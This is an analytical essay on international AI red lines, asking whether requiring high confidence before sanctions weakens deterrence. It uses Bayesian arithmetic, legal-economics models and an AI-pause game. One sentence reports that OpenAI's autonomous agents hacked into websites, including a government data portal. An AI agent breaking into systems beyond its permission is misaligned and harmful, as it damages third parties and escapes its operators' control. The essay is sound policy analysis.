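# Deterrence When Sanctions for Crossing an AI Red Line Require High Confidence

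## AI red lines, sanctions and the demand for high confidence

An AI red line is a use, behaviour or development of artificial intelligence that an agreement forbids outright. Scientists, campaigners and governments have proposed many since 2024, often with a call for enforcement. Enforcement requires evidence, and an agreement that takes the risk of wrongful punishment seriously will allow its harshest sanctions only when the evidence is very strong. This can weaken deterrence, because a state or company that expects the evidence against it to stay weak may decide that the sanctions will not apply to it.

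Suppose a group of states has capped the size of training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, and requires each member to declare its large ones. Satellite images of one member's territory show a new substation and rows of cooling units beside a building that appears in none of its declarations. Customs records leave several thousand AI chips unaccounted for. An engineer who has left the country describes an enormous run there, but only at second hand. The government replies that the building runs existing models for paying customers, which takes the same chips and about as much electricity. The other members think the state has probably exceeded the cap, but their agreement lets them cut off its chip supply only if they are close to certain. They are not that confident, so they cannot impose the sanction, and the state could have predicted this before it started building.

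The suspected state is here the possible violator. The other members, who judge the evidence and impose any sanctions, are the responder.

### What the red lines forbid, and whom they bind

Proposals differ in what they restrict. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes forbidden uses from forbidden behaviours. For example, a ban on social scoring limits what people may do with a system that is capable of it, while a ban on helping with biological weapons limits the system itself, which must refuse whoever asks. The best-known list is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of AI scientists. One of its five red lines prohibits any system that can replicate or upgrade itself without people's explicit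 approval and participation. Other proposals would stop the work much earlier. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June 2026, argues for an international ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans.

According to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, penalties after the fact are the usual way to govern uses, while behaviours may also need design requirements that apply before a system is deployed. According to the OECD essay, neither fines nor criminal penalties can deter behaviours that lead to an irreversible loss of human control. That is surely true of the AI system itself, but penalties can influence whoever decides to start a forbidden training run or skip the tests, if they expect to be penalised.

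As of December 2026, hardly any of this creates binding obligations between states. The firmest rules are domestic or regional, chiefly the European Union's AI Act, which bans public social scoring and subliminal manipulation, among other uses. In Sonntagsblatt's interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, the Freiburg law scholar pointed out that high-risk AI models, unlike other high-risk technologies, have no international treaty. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts that American companies have given President Trump pledges on monitoring and outside audits, which he called "morally binding". Seven companies signed up to a further text that the French presidency announced on 9 November, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the official communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions regime.

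Governments have also been slow. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal from September 2025, asked them to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, and with less than a month left they have not done so. In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders endorsed a non-binding statement asking UN members to explore a new institution for setting standards and enabling verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain and France as absent. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, but the November session in Geneva ended with an agreement to talk for two more years and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

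The leaders of the two main AI powers, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A treaty with inspectors and penalties would go much further and seems unlikely. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

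On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed something broader, a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. Leaders would sign it at a summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the technology serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of them includes a penalty or specifies the proof one would require. Those choices are still open, which is a good reason to work out their consequences now.

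### Whether, who and why

"The evidence is inconclusive" can mean several things, and a responder in doubt about one of them may be quite sure of the others.

The party deciding on sanctions may not know whether the forbidden act happened. An undeclared building poses this problem because a breach and a lawful business look alike in satellite images. Some red lines are even harder to check because crossing them leaves almost no outward trace. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2025) reports that participants in a closed meeting of experts doubted anyone could verify whether a human who approves a weapon system's choices is judging them or merely rubber-stamping them. The understanding between Trump and Xi would face this difficulty.

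Sometimes an attack is evident but the attacker is unknown. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham inferred from its speed and nature that the attackers had used AI tools, but Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the authorities had not determined who they were. A red line against AI-enabled attacks on governments would clearly have been breached, with no identified attacker to sanction.

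The responder may also know what happened and whose system did it, but not whether anyone intended it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked what would happen if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not mounting a deliberate attack.

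These doubts compound, so a responder that is 90% sure that the act took place, 90% sure of the culprit if it did, and 90% sure of the intent if it has the right culprit is only about 73% sure that this state did this on purpose (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An agreement can reduce the number of things the responder has to prove. The IDAIS statement defines its red lines by what a system does or can do, so the responder does not have to prove intent. The statement also asks for domestic registration of training runs above a set threshold. Under such a requirement, the responder need only show that a run above the threshold took place and that nobody registered it, without showing what the model could do or what it was for.

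### The same evidence, different verdicts

An *evidence bar* is the strength of evidence that an agreement requires before the responder may impose a given sanction. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a violation occurred than if it did not. Suppose a pattern of power use like the one at the undeclared building would show up at 40% of sites that hide a forbidden run and at 5% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio would be 40 divided by 5, or 8.

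That number alone does not tell the responder how confident to be. Confidence also depends on the *prior*, the probability that the responder gave to a breach before it saw the evidence. Bayes' rule joins the two:

odds of a breach after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A responder that began at 10% held odds of 1 to 9. Multiplied by 8 they become 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or 47%. Here is the same evidence in the hands of three different responders, with the likelihood ratio that each would need in order to reach 95%:

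| Belief in a breach beforehand | Belief after evidence with a ratio of 8 | Ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 931 |
| 10% | 47% | 171 |
| 50% | 89% | 19 |

All three have reasoned correctly. An ally that trusts the suspected state concludes that it is probably innocent, a rival that always expected cheating is nearly ready to punish it, and each may well accuse the other of bad faith. So if an agreement specifies only "high confidence", the amount of evidence required depends on who is judging.

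More evidence helps, but only to a limited extent. Two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, have a combined ratio of 64. Together they would raise the middle responder's confidence from 10% to 88%, still short of 95%. Findings are also rarely independent. A commercial data centre would explain both the power use and many of the missing chips, so the second finding would multiply the odds by much less than 8.

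The middle row also shows how easily a responder can punish the wrong party. If 10 of 100 sites hide a forbidden run, the suspicious power pattern would turn up at 4 of those 10 and at 4 or 5 of the 90 honest sites. If a responder sanctioned every site with the pattern, about half of the sanctions would be *false positives*, meaning sanctions on parties that had complied.

### Why anyone would want a high bar

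The arithmetic is a reason for caution. If an agreement works, breaches are rare, so a larger share of alarms are false and the responder needs stronger evidence to reach the same confidence that a breach has occurred.

The demand for high confidence also reflects the harm a mistaken sanction could do. A decision to cut a nuclear-armed state off from advanced chips is harder to reverse than a wrongful fine on a company, which a court can order repaid. A wrongly accused government knows it is innocent but may be unable to show this without opening secret sites to its rivals. It sees the sanction as an attack disguised as law enforcement and has strong reason to retaliate, which can lead to a conflict over a violation that never happened.

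The agreement would also be unlikely to survive many sanctions imposed by mistake on members that had kept the rules. A column in The Indian Express observes that China is the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability, and concludes that no regime can succeed without it. A mistaken sanction that drove either country out would therefore make the agreement fail. The remaining members would also see that following the rules had not protected a country from sanctions.

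The most serious worry about a low evidence bar is probably pretext, because a state could weaken a competitor and call it enforcement without anyone making an honest mistake. The obvious sanctions for breaking an AI agreement are limits on chips and computing power, which rivals already impose for reasons of their own. AsiaOne reports that in the week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how far governments can go on claims about forbidden weapons programmes that inspectors afterwards fail to find.

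### Milder answers to weaker evidence

A responder that requires high confidence for its harshest sanction can still take milder measures on weaker evidence. The usual proposal is a *ladder of responses*, a set of measures whose severity rises with the strength of the evidence. In the case of the undeclared building, the members might ask for an explanation and a site visit once a breach looked 40% likely, track chip shipments and suspend joint research at 70%, and cut off chips, the top sanction, only at 95%. (The percentages are invented, and only their rising order matters.) Harsher measures require stronger proof because they do more harm if imposed by mistake, whereas a site visit does little harm to an honest state. The milder measures can also improve the evidence, since a visit may clear the suspect or strengthen the case against it.

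The objection is that a violator weighs only the sanctions it expects the evidence to trigger. If it can hold the responder's confidence at around 60%, the threat of a chip cut-off will not deter it, because it expects to face only some awkward questions and a visit for which it has had time to prepare. Many governments would gladly accept that in exchange for a forbidden model. On psychological harms, some participants in The Future Society's meeting similarly feared that industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts could prevent action altogether.

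Making the ladder's low rungs harsher brings back the original problem. If a measure is mild enough for an innocent state to tolerate easily, a guilty state can tolerate it easily too. Harsh sanctions imposed at 60% confidence will, if that estimate is sound, hit an innocent state four times in ten. They carry the same risks of retaliation, walkout and pretext that led the drafters to require high confidence. The ladder can deter only if some response to weak evidence hurts violators enough to change their minds but hurts honest members little enough that they stay.

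## How a high evidence bar changes a violator's calculation

A state considering crossing a red line weighs the gain against the possible sanction. It cannot know in advance what evidence the responder will obtain, so it has to estimate how likely a sanction is if it crosses the line and how likely one is if it complies. The evidence bar affects both estimates. Economists worked out how by studying courts, where a judge has to decide how much proof to demand.

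### The condition for deterrence

A violator collects its gain and expects to lose the sanction multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A state that complies forgoes the gain but still runs some risk, because innocent conduct sometimes produces incriminating evidence. If the state cares only about average outcomes, it will comply when

(chance of sanction if it violates − chance of sanction if it complies) × sanction ≥ gain

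The left-hand side is the *deterrence margin*, the expected penalty if one violates minus the expected penalty if one complies.

Deterrence depends on the chance that a violator is sanctioned minus the chance that a compliant state is, because complying does not remove the risk of a wrongful sanction. Suppose a responder cuts off chips to 60% of violators, but also to 50% of compliant states. Complying would then lower a state's risk by only ten percentage points. If the responder chose its targets at random, the sanction would deter nobody, however harsh it was.

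Wrongful convictions do not weaken deterrence for every crime. Lando (2002), in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, gives the example of murder. A person who decides against killing someone runs almost no risk of being convicted of that murder, because there is no victim and no investigation. The police might still blame that person for someone else's crime, but they might do so whether or not the person had killed anyone. Garoupa and Rizzolli, in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, accept that such cases exist but argue that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence in general.

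AI red lines include both situations. An undeclared data centre can attract suspicion whether or not it hides a forbidden training run, so the risk of sanctions that a compliant state faces must be subtracted in full from the risk a violator faces. A cyberattack on a ministry prompts an investigation only after it has happened, so a state that holds back avoids nearly all the risk its own attack would have created, and there is little to subtract.

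### The same violator under two bars

An invented example shows how much the bar matters. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers describe no real agreement.

Suppose the responder combines all its evidence into a single score. Luck affects the score, which follows a bell curve (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1) centred on 0 if the state complied and on 1.5 if it violated. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, also uses two overlapping curves, in which any score can come from a guilty or an innocent party but high scores come more often from the guilty. The state would lose 1 from the top sanction and gain 0.3 from crossing the red line.

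The likelihood ratio at any score is the height of the violators' curve divided by the height of the compliers' curve. Midway between the two centres, at 0.75, the curves cross and the ratio is 1. At 2.5 it is about 14, which would make a responder that began with an even prior (a 50% belief in a breach) 93% confident. These are the results for those two bars and for two in between:

| Evidence bar | Likelihood ratio at the bar | Confidence at the bar, from an even prior | Chance of sanction if it violates | Chance of sanction if it complies | Deterrence margin | Sanction needed to deter |
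|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 50% | 77.3% | 22.7% | 0.547 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 75% | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0.433 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 87% | 30.9% | 2.3% | 0.286 | 1.05 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 93% | 15.9% | 0.6% | 0.152 | 1.97 |

With the bar at 0.75, the margin of 0.547 is well above the gain of 0.3, so the state complies. With the bar at 2.5, the margin is only 0.152, about half the gain, and the state goes ahead. It knows it will be sanctioned about one time in six and judges the gain worth the risk. The state switches from complying to violating at a bar of about 1.95, or 86% confidence. This violator would obey a rule set at 86% but break one set at 93%, though a drafter might easily treat both as "high confidence".

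The last column is the gain divided by the difference between the two chances. The sanction must be more than three and a half times as large under the higher bar as under the lower one.

### An experiment with wrongful fines and lucky thieves

Raising the bar from 0.75 to 2.5 spares 22 more of every 100 compliant states a wrongful sanction, but it also lets 61 more of every 100 violators escape. Under the condition, a one-percentage-point increase in either error rate weakens deterrence by the same amount, so wrongful sanctions are a problem for deterrence as well as fairness.

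Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this on 192 students in Milan. Each student could steal €10 from a stranger, knowing the chance of a €10 fine for stealing and the chance of the same fine for not stealing. A fined thief kept the loot. In the first study, 48 students made this choice under several combinations of errors:

| Chance that a thief escapes the fine | Chance that an honest player pays it | Share who stole |
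|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 81.3% |
| 0% | 50% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% |

In each of the last three rows, stealing raises the chance of a fine by 50 percentage points. The deterrence margin is therefore €5, against a gain of €10 from stealing, and the theft rates are similar, as expected. Fining honest players half the time weakened deterrence about as much as failing to fine half the thieves.

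In the second study, 144 other students each made one decision, and the two errors no longer had the same effect. When thieves might escape the fine, 75.0% of students stole, compared with 91.7% when honest players might be fined. Rizzolli and Stanca attributed this to ordinary risk aversion. An honest player who began with €10 and paid a wrongful fine was left with nothing, whereas a thief who paid the fine still had €10, and most people feel the loss of their last ten euros more. To check this explanation, they changed the starting sums. Among students who began with nothing and might escape the fine, 94.4% stole. Among those who began with €20 and might be wrongly fined, 77.8% did. Once the students had the same amount at stake, the type of error made no difference.

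A government might react like the students with €10 if a wrongful chip cut-off would ruin it, so some caution about false positives probably helps deterrence. That does not justify a bar of 2.5, which would deter better than a bar of 0.75 only if a wrongful sanction counted nearly three times as heavily as an escape (61 divided by 22). The students also knew the exact odds and were playing for small sums, while a government would have to guess how its rivals judge evidence.

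### Why deterrence peaks at a likelihood ratio of 1

Lando considers a piece of evidence that appears with probability *p* after a violation and *q* after compliance. If the responder commits to sanctioning on that evidence, it adds *p* times the sanction to the expected penalty for violating and *q* times the sanction to the expected penalty for complying. The deterrence margin grows if *p* is larger than *q* and shrinks if it is smaller. To deter as much as possible, the responder should therefore sanction whenever the likelihood ratio, *p*/*q*, is above 1 and never when it is below 1. Lando adds that grading the sanction by the strength of the evidence would not improve on this rule if deterrence were the only aim.

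*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* (Demougin and Fluet, 2004) reaches the same result in a model of accidents, where people choose how much care to take and courts see only imperfect signs of it. The model uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics. For any rate of false positives that a court will tolerate, it catches the most wrongdoers by setting a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. At a cutoff of *k*, allowing one more percentage point of wrongful findings adds *k* points of correct ones, a net gain of *k* − 1, so lowering the cutoff improves deterrence until *k* reaches 1. An earlier paper, *Preponderance of Evidence* (Demougin and Fluet, 2002), found that the preponderance standard still gives the strongest incentives when the parties have unequal access to evidence and distort it.

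In the running example, lowering the bar slightly from 2.5 raises the chance of sanctioning a violator about 14 times as much as it raises the chance of sanctioning a compliant state. Below 0.75, lowering the bar further raises the chance of a wrongful sanction more than the chance of a correct one. A bar at 0 would catch 93% of violators but also sanction half of all compliant states. The margin between those two rates would be 0.433, the same as with a bar at 1.5, which wrongly sanctions only 7% of compliant states.

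Lando calls this rule "preponderance of the evidence". It leaves out what the judge believed before seeing the evidence, so it differs from asking whether the accused is more likely guilty than not. Lando imagines two groups, one in which almost nobody would consider theft and another in which nearly everyone steals when it pays. A court that cares only about deterrence should give the same verdict on the same evidence in both, even though an accused person from the first group is much less likely to be guilty.

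If an agreement defines its bar as a level of confidence, a trusting responder needs stronger evidence to reach it. A responder that initially sees a 10% chance of a violation becomes 93% confident only at a likelihood ratio of about 124, which raises the evidence bar from 2.5 to nearly 4. A violator then has a 0.7% chance of being sanctioned, and the responder would need a sanction of about 44 to deter it. A widely trusted country would therefore have almost no reason to fear sanctions. The same would gradually become true of every country if the agreement worked and breaches became rare.

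If the bar that deters best persuades every state to comply, every sanction falls on a compliant state. With the bar at 0.75, compliant states are sanctioned 23% of the time. Lando accepts this, as in the textbook case where an employer knows that the incentives worked but still withholds the bonus after a bad result, because the incentives would otherwise stop working. A court can perhaps hold to such a rule, but it is hard to imagine a group of governments cutting off a nuclear power that they believe to be innocent, just to keep up the incentive for others. Demougin and Fluet conclude that a society that cares about avoiding error as well as deterrence should demand more proof.

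### Lawful work that a low bar discourages

Kaplow raises a different objection in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. In the simplest models, a party chooses only between a forbidden act and a permitted one, and wrongful sanctions matter only because they make the permitted act less attractive. Kaplow adds people who have no interest in doing harm but want to do something useful that looks like the forbidden act, and who can avoid suspicion by giving it up. For instance, doctors who fear mistaken malpractice verdicts turn away high-risk patients, and firms that fear competition lawsuits hold back from cutting prices.

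A company in the running example might want to build a large, lawful data centre in a place where inspectors could mistake it for a forbidden one. If the bar is 0.75, the company expects to lose 0.227 through wrongful sanctions, so it drops any project worth less than that. Raising the bar to 2.5 cuts that expected loss to 0.006, and the company builds nearly everything it wanted to.

In this model, anyone can avoid sanctions by doing nothing, so a lower evidence bar always deters more harm, and the only reason not to lower it further is that doing so also deters lawful activity. A likelihood ratio of 1 therefore has no special role. The best bar depends on how much harm a violation does, how many parties are close to committing one, and how common and valuable the lawful activities that resemble violations are. Kaplow considers this the more realistic model for most areas of law, and it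 seems more realistic for AI too, since a permitted data centre and a forbidden one contain the same machines.

The objection does not automatically favour a high bar. The bar should be higher because lawful AI development is widespread and valuable, but the potentially enormous harm that red lines are meant to prevent is a reason to lower it. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) questions the common view that high stakes justify strict proof. A graver case makes a mistaken acquittal more harmful as well as a mistaken conviction, and if both harms grow in the same proportion, the appropriate standard of proof does not change.

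The calculation changes again if the responder wants to stop an ongoing activity. Kaplow's 2013 article compares this to medicine. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient is healthy and the test result is uninformative, but treatment would save a sick patient's life and would harm a healthy one only a hundredth as much as it would help a sick one. The doctor should treat the patient. By the same reasoning, a responder could be right to ask for a pause in a suspicious training run on evidence too weak to justify punishment, if the pause would do little harm to an honest developer.

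### Whether a larger sanction can compensate

If a high bar makes the sanction unlikely, one remedy is to make it harsher. In the running example, a sanction of 2 would restore deterrence even at a bar of 2.5, because the margin would be 0.305, just above the gain of 0.3. This is an old idea in the economics of crime, where in many models the best policy is to check rarely and punish as hard as possible.

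One difficulty is that sanctions can only be so large. Demougin and Fluet assume that people who cause accidents cannot pay more than they own, so a court cannot simply double the damages. Similarly, a responder that threatens to cut off a state's chips can take away only those the state still imports. The United States already restricts which chips China can buy, so the threat of a complete cut-off is weaker than it would have been before.

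The other difficulty is that a harsher sanction may lead the responder to ask for more proof. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argued that policymakers cannot choose the penalty and the chance of conviction separately. Jurors who must have no reasonable doubt convict less often as the penalty rises, and a very heavy penalty may therefore encourage crime. *Criminal procedure*, a set of lecture notes from the Prague University of Economics and Business, goes through the model. A juror compares the harm of convicting an innocent person, which grows with the penalty, with the harm of acquitting a guilty one, which does not. The juror convicts only if the probability of guilt is above

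harm of a wrongful conviction ÷ (harm of a wrongful conviction + harm of a wrongful acquittal)

A heavier penalty raises this threshold. The model predicts that if a potential criminal is less averse to risk than the juror, raising the penalty past some level lowers the chance of conviction so much that the criminal is better off than before. It does not establish that real penalties have reached that level.

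To apply Andreoni's idea to the running example, suppose the responder considers a wrongful sanction twice as bad when it is twice as large, while the harm of ignoring a breach stays the same. When the sanction doubles from 1 to 2, the likelihood ratio the responder demands also doubles, from about 14 to 28. The confidence required from an even prior rises only from 93% to just under 97%, but the violator's chance of being sanctioned falls from 16% to 7%. The deterrence margin drops from 0.152 to 0.141, so the harsher sanction deters slightly less. Under this assumption, no sanction of any size would bring the margin much above 0.15, so the responder could never deter a violator that stands to gain 0.3.

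Experiments give mixed support to the theory that people are less willing to punish when guilt is uncertain and the sanction is larger. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015) found that higher fines could have this effect in the laboratory. *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) found no such effect. Its experiment put 504 people into groups of three. One member could take points from another, and the third, who had nothing to gain either way, drew a coloured ball that hinted at what had happened and decided whether to punish. Deciders punished 64.8% of the time after drawing a black ball, which suggested guilt, and 17.7% of the time after drawing a white one. The deciders took the balls' reliability into account, but doubling the sanction from 10 to 20 points made no difference to how often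 they punished.

That only partly supports the case for harsh sanctions, because the potential takers in the same experiment also ignored the size of the sanction, though they responded strongly to the probability of punishment. Baumann and Friehe suggest that the results could conflict because each participant in the other experiment saw several sizes of fine and may therefore have paid more attention to them.

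The Prague notes describe a 2005 study by the economist David Bjerk of real prosecutions under American "three strikes" laws, which generally impose a life sentence for a third violent felony. Prosecutors responded to the laws by reducing more charges to misdemeanours, which spared defendants the life sentence, but conviction rates at trial did not change significantly. Governments seem more likely to resemble these prosecutors than the students in Baumann and Friehe's experiment, because a harsh sanction would hurt them too if the target retaliated.

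### Deterrence in an AI pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to AI directly. In this model from November 2026, two countries agree to pause work on frontier AI. One leads and the other is six months behind. Each country receives one of four payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
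| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan chose the values behind these payoffs for illustration rather than estimating them from data. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Successful cheating raises the violator's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, but being caught lowers it from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. The violator in the running example has almost the same threshold, because its gain is 30% of the sanction, but Gan's model has no wrongful sanctions to subtract because its monitors never accuse anyone falsely.

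A 32% chance of exposing a violator in time is low, and modest monitoring can achieve it. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Findings that arrive at random at an average rate of 0.0319 a month, or one every 31 months, would have a 32% chance of exposing it before it caught up. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly rate of findings, and each gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556.

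Gan assumes that any timely finding is good enough to act on. The following calculation drops that assumption and is not from Gan's paper. If only some findings clear the evidence bar, the countries need more of them to keep the same 32% chance of a response. They need twice as many when half clear the bar, and in general the required rate is the original rate divided by the share that clears it. At the start of the pause, they can meet the higher rate only if at least 0.0319 ÷ 0.0556, or 57%, of findings are strong enough to act on.

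The requirement becomes stricter later. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster and leaves less time to find it. Gan calculated the first three columns here, and the last one applies the same division:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month if all count | Share that must clear the bar |
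|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | more than 100% |

At month 24, the pause fails even if the countries act on every finding. Before then, whether it survives can depend on the evidence bar. If findings varied in strength like the scores in the running example, 57% would clear a bar of about 1.3, which corresponds to 70% confidence from an even prior. At a bar of 2.5, only 16% would pass, and the countries would need more than three and a half times the monitoring they are willing to pay for.

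This extension is probably too strict in judging each finding separately, since two weak findings might together justify a response that neither would justify alone. Halving the cost of monitoring would also help a great deal, by lowering the initial share from 57% to 29%.

Even at the 32% figure, a country that cheated anyway, through recklessness or by misjudging the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. That may be tolerable for an ordinary treaty, but not for a red line meant to prevent an irreversible disaster.

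Gan's model also shows why a terrible sanction may not be credible. The sanction is a race, which hurts the country that restarts it as well as the one that cheated. With the payoffs above, restarting is worthwhile because racing brings 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan then uses the much higher risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather fall behind than race, so the follower has no reason to fear a response, however good the evidence is. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

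### How much deterrence a high bar leaves

A high bar rarely removes deterrence entirely. Even with the bar at 2.5, the margin in the running example is 0.152, so a company that expected to gain only 0.1 from skipping a required test would still comply. A high bar fails to deter violators with a lot to gain compared with what the responder can credibly take from them. These include the violators that matter most, such as a government that believes a forbidden model would give it a decisive military lead.

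Better evidence can make a high bar work as a deterrent where a bigger sanction cannot. Suppose that inspections and chip tracking moved the violators' curve from 1.5 to 3, doubling its distance from the compliers' curve. A responder could then require the same 93% confidence and still sanction 73% of violators and fewer than 1% of compliant states. The margin would be about 0.73, higher than the original evidence allowed at any bar. Demanding near certainty is therefore workable when violations usually leave strong traces. When they leave only moderate traces, the demand protects compliant states but leaves most violators unsanctioned, so violators have a strong reason to keep their traces moderate.

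## What happens when violators know the responder will wait for certainty

An agreement can specify how much evidence a sanction requires, but its members decide whether to impose one only after they have seen the evidence. By then it is too late to deter the violation. They can only weigh what they gain by punishing the right party against what they lose by punishing the wrong one, so they often have reason to wait until they are surer. A state considering crossing a red line can predict that they will wait and plan around it.

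### A responder that decides afterwards

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberattacks, with one defender (the responder) and any number of potential attackers (the possible violators). One possible violator may, by chance, get an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The responder then receives a signal, which represents everything it can learn about whether an attack took place and who carried it out, and decides which possible violators to punish, if any.

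An attacker gains *x* from the attack and loses 1 if the responder punishes it. The responder gains *y* by punishing a guilty party, for instance because this disrupts the attack or builds a reputation. If it punishes an innocent party, it gets *y* − 1, which is a loss. It therefore punishes a suspect only if it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. A responder that gains only 0.05 from punishing the guilty will behave as if a treaty required 95% confidence, even if no treaty does. A suspect attacks if *x* is larger than the deterrence margin for a sanction of 1, which is the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment.

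The responder can make three errors. It can raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported a Russian intrusion that was really a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan. It can miss an attack, as Iran did for over a year while the Stuxnet worm disrupted its centrifuges. It can also blame the wrong culprit. In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

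### Why occasional proof can increase violations

Baliga and colleagues give an example in which better evidence increases attacks. A single suspect always has the opportunity to attack and would gain 1/3 by doing so. The responder's bar is 50%. An alarm goes off after 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there was no attack, so its likelihood ratio is 3.

If the suspect never attacked, the responder would dismiss every alarm as false, and attacking would carry no risk. If the suspect always attacked, the responder would punish it after every alarm. Attacking would then raise its chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, which would outweigh the gain. In the only stable outcome, both are unpredictable. The suspect attacks just often enough that an alarm leaves the responder exactly 50% confident of an attack, and the responder punishes just often enough to make attacking and holding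 back equally attractive.

Being 50% confident means odds of 1 to 1. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 3, so the odds before the alarm must be 1 to 3, which means the suspect attacks with probability 1/4. If the responder punishes a share *r* of alarms, attacking raises the chance of punishment by (3/4 − 1/4) × *r*. This equals the gain of 1/3 when *r* is 2/3.

Now suppose the responder discovers a snippet of code that only this suspect uses. The snippet proves guilt, and the responder finds it after 25% of attacks. Another 50% of attacks set off only the ordinary alarm, and the responder still misses the remaining 25%. False alarms are as common as before. The likelihood ratio of an ordinary alarm falls from 3 to 2, because some of the attacks that used to set it off now produce proof instead. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*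 (2018), Baliga explains that the old evidence becomes less convincing because the responder would expect its improved intelligence to have caught a real attack.

If the suspect still attacked a quarter of the time, an ordinary alarm would leave the responder only 40% confident of an attack, so it would wait for proof. But a 25% chance of losing 1 would not deter a suspect that gains 1/3 by attacking. Attacks therefore become more common until the suspect attacks a third of the time, when an ordinary alarm again makes the responder 50% confident. The responder then punishes every proven attack and a third of ordinary alarms. An attacker's chance of punishment is 1/4 + (1/2 − 1/4) × 1/3 = 1/3, so its expected loss equals its gain.

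| | Ordinary alarm only | Occasional proof as well |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an ordinary alarm | 3 | 2 |
| Probability of an attack | 25% | 33% |
| Chance of punishment after an ordinary alarm | 67% | 33% |
| Chance of punishment if it attacks | 50% | 42% |
| Chance of punishment if it does not | 17% | 8% |

The new evidence halves an innocent suspect's risk of punishment but raises the number of attacks by a third. With these numbers, the responder is worse off overall if an attack harms it by more than the 1/2 it recovers by punishing the attacker.

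In an AI agreement, the ordinary alarm might be a suspicious pattern of power use, and the snippet might be a chip log that sometimes proves an illicit training run. Members who might have acted on the power data alone before the log existed would now ask why the log showed nothing, and the accused state would cite it as evidence of innocence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would probably make an agreement more stable by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. That argument assumes that nobody has compromised the verification mechanisms, whereas the log in this example misses three illicit runs in four.

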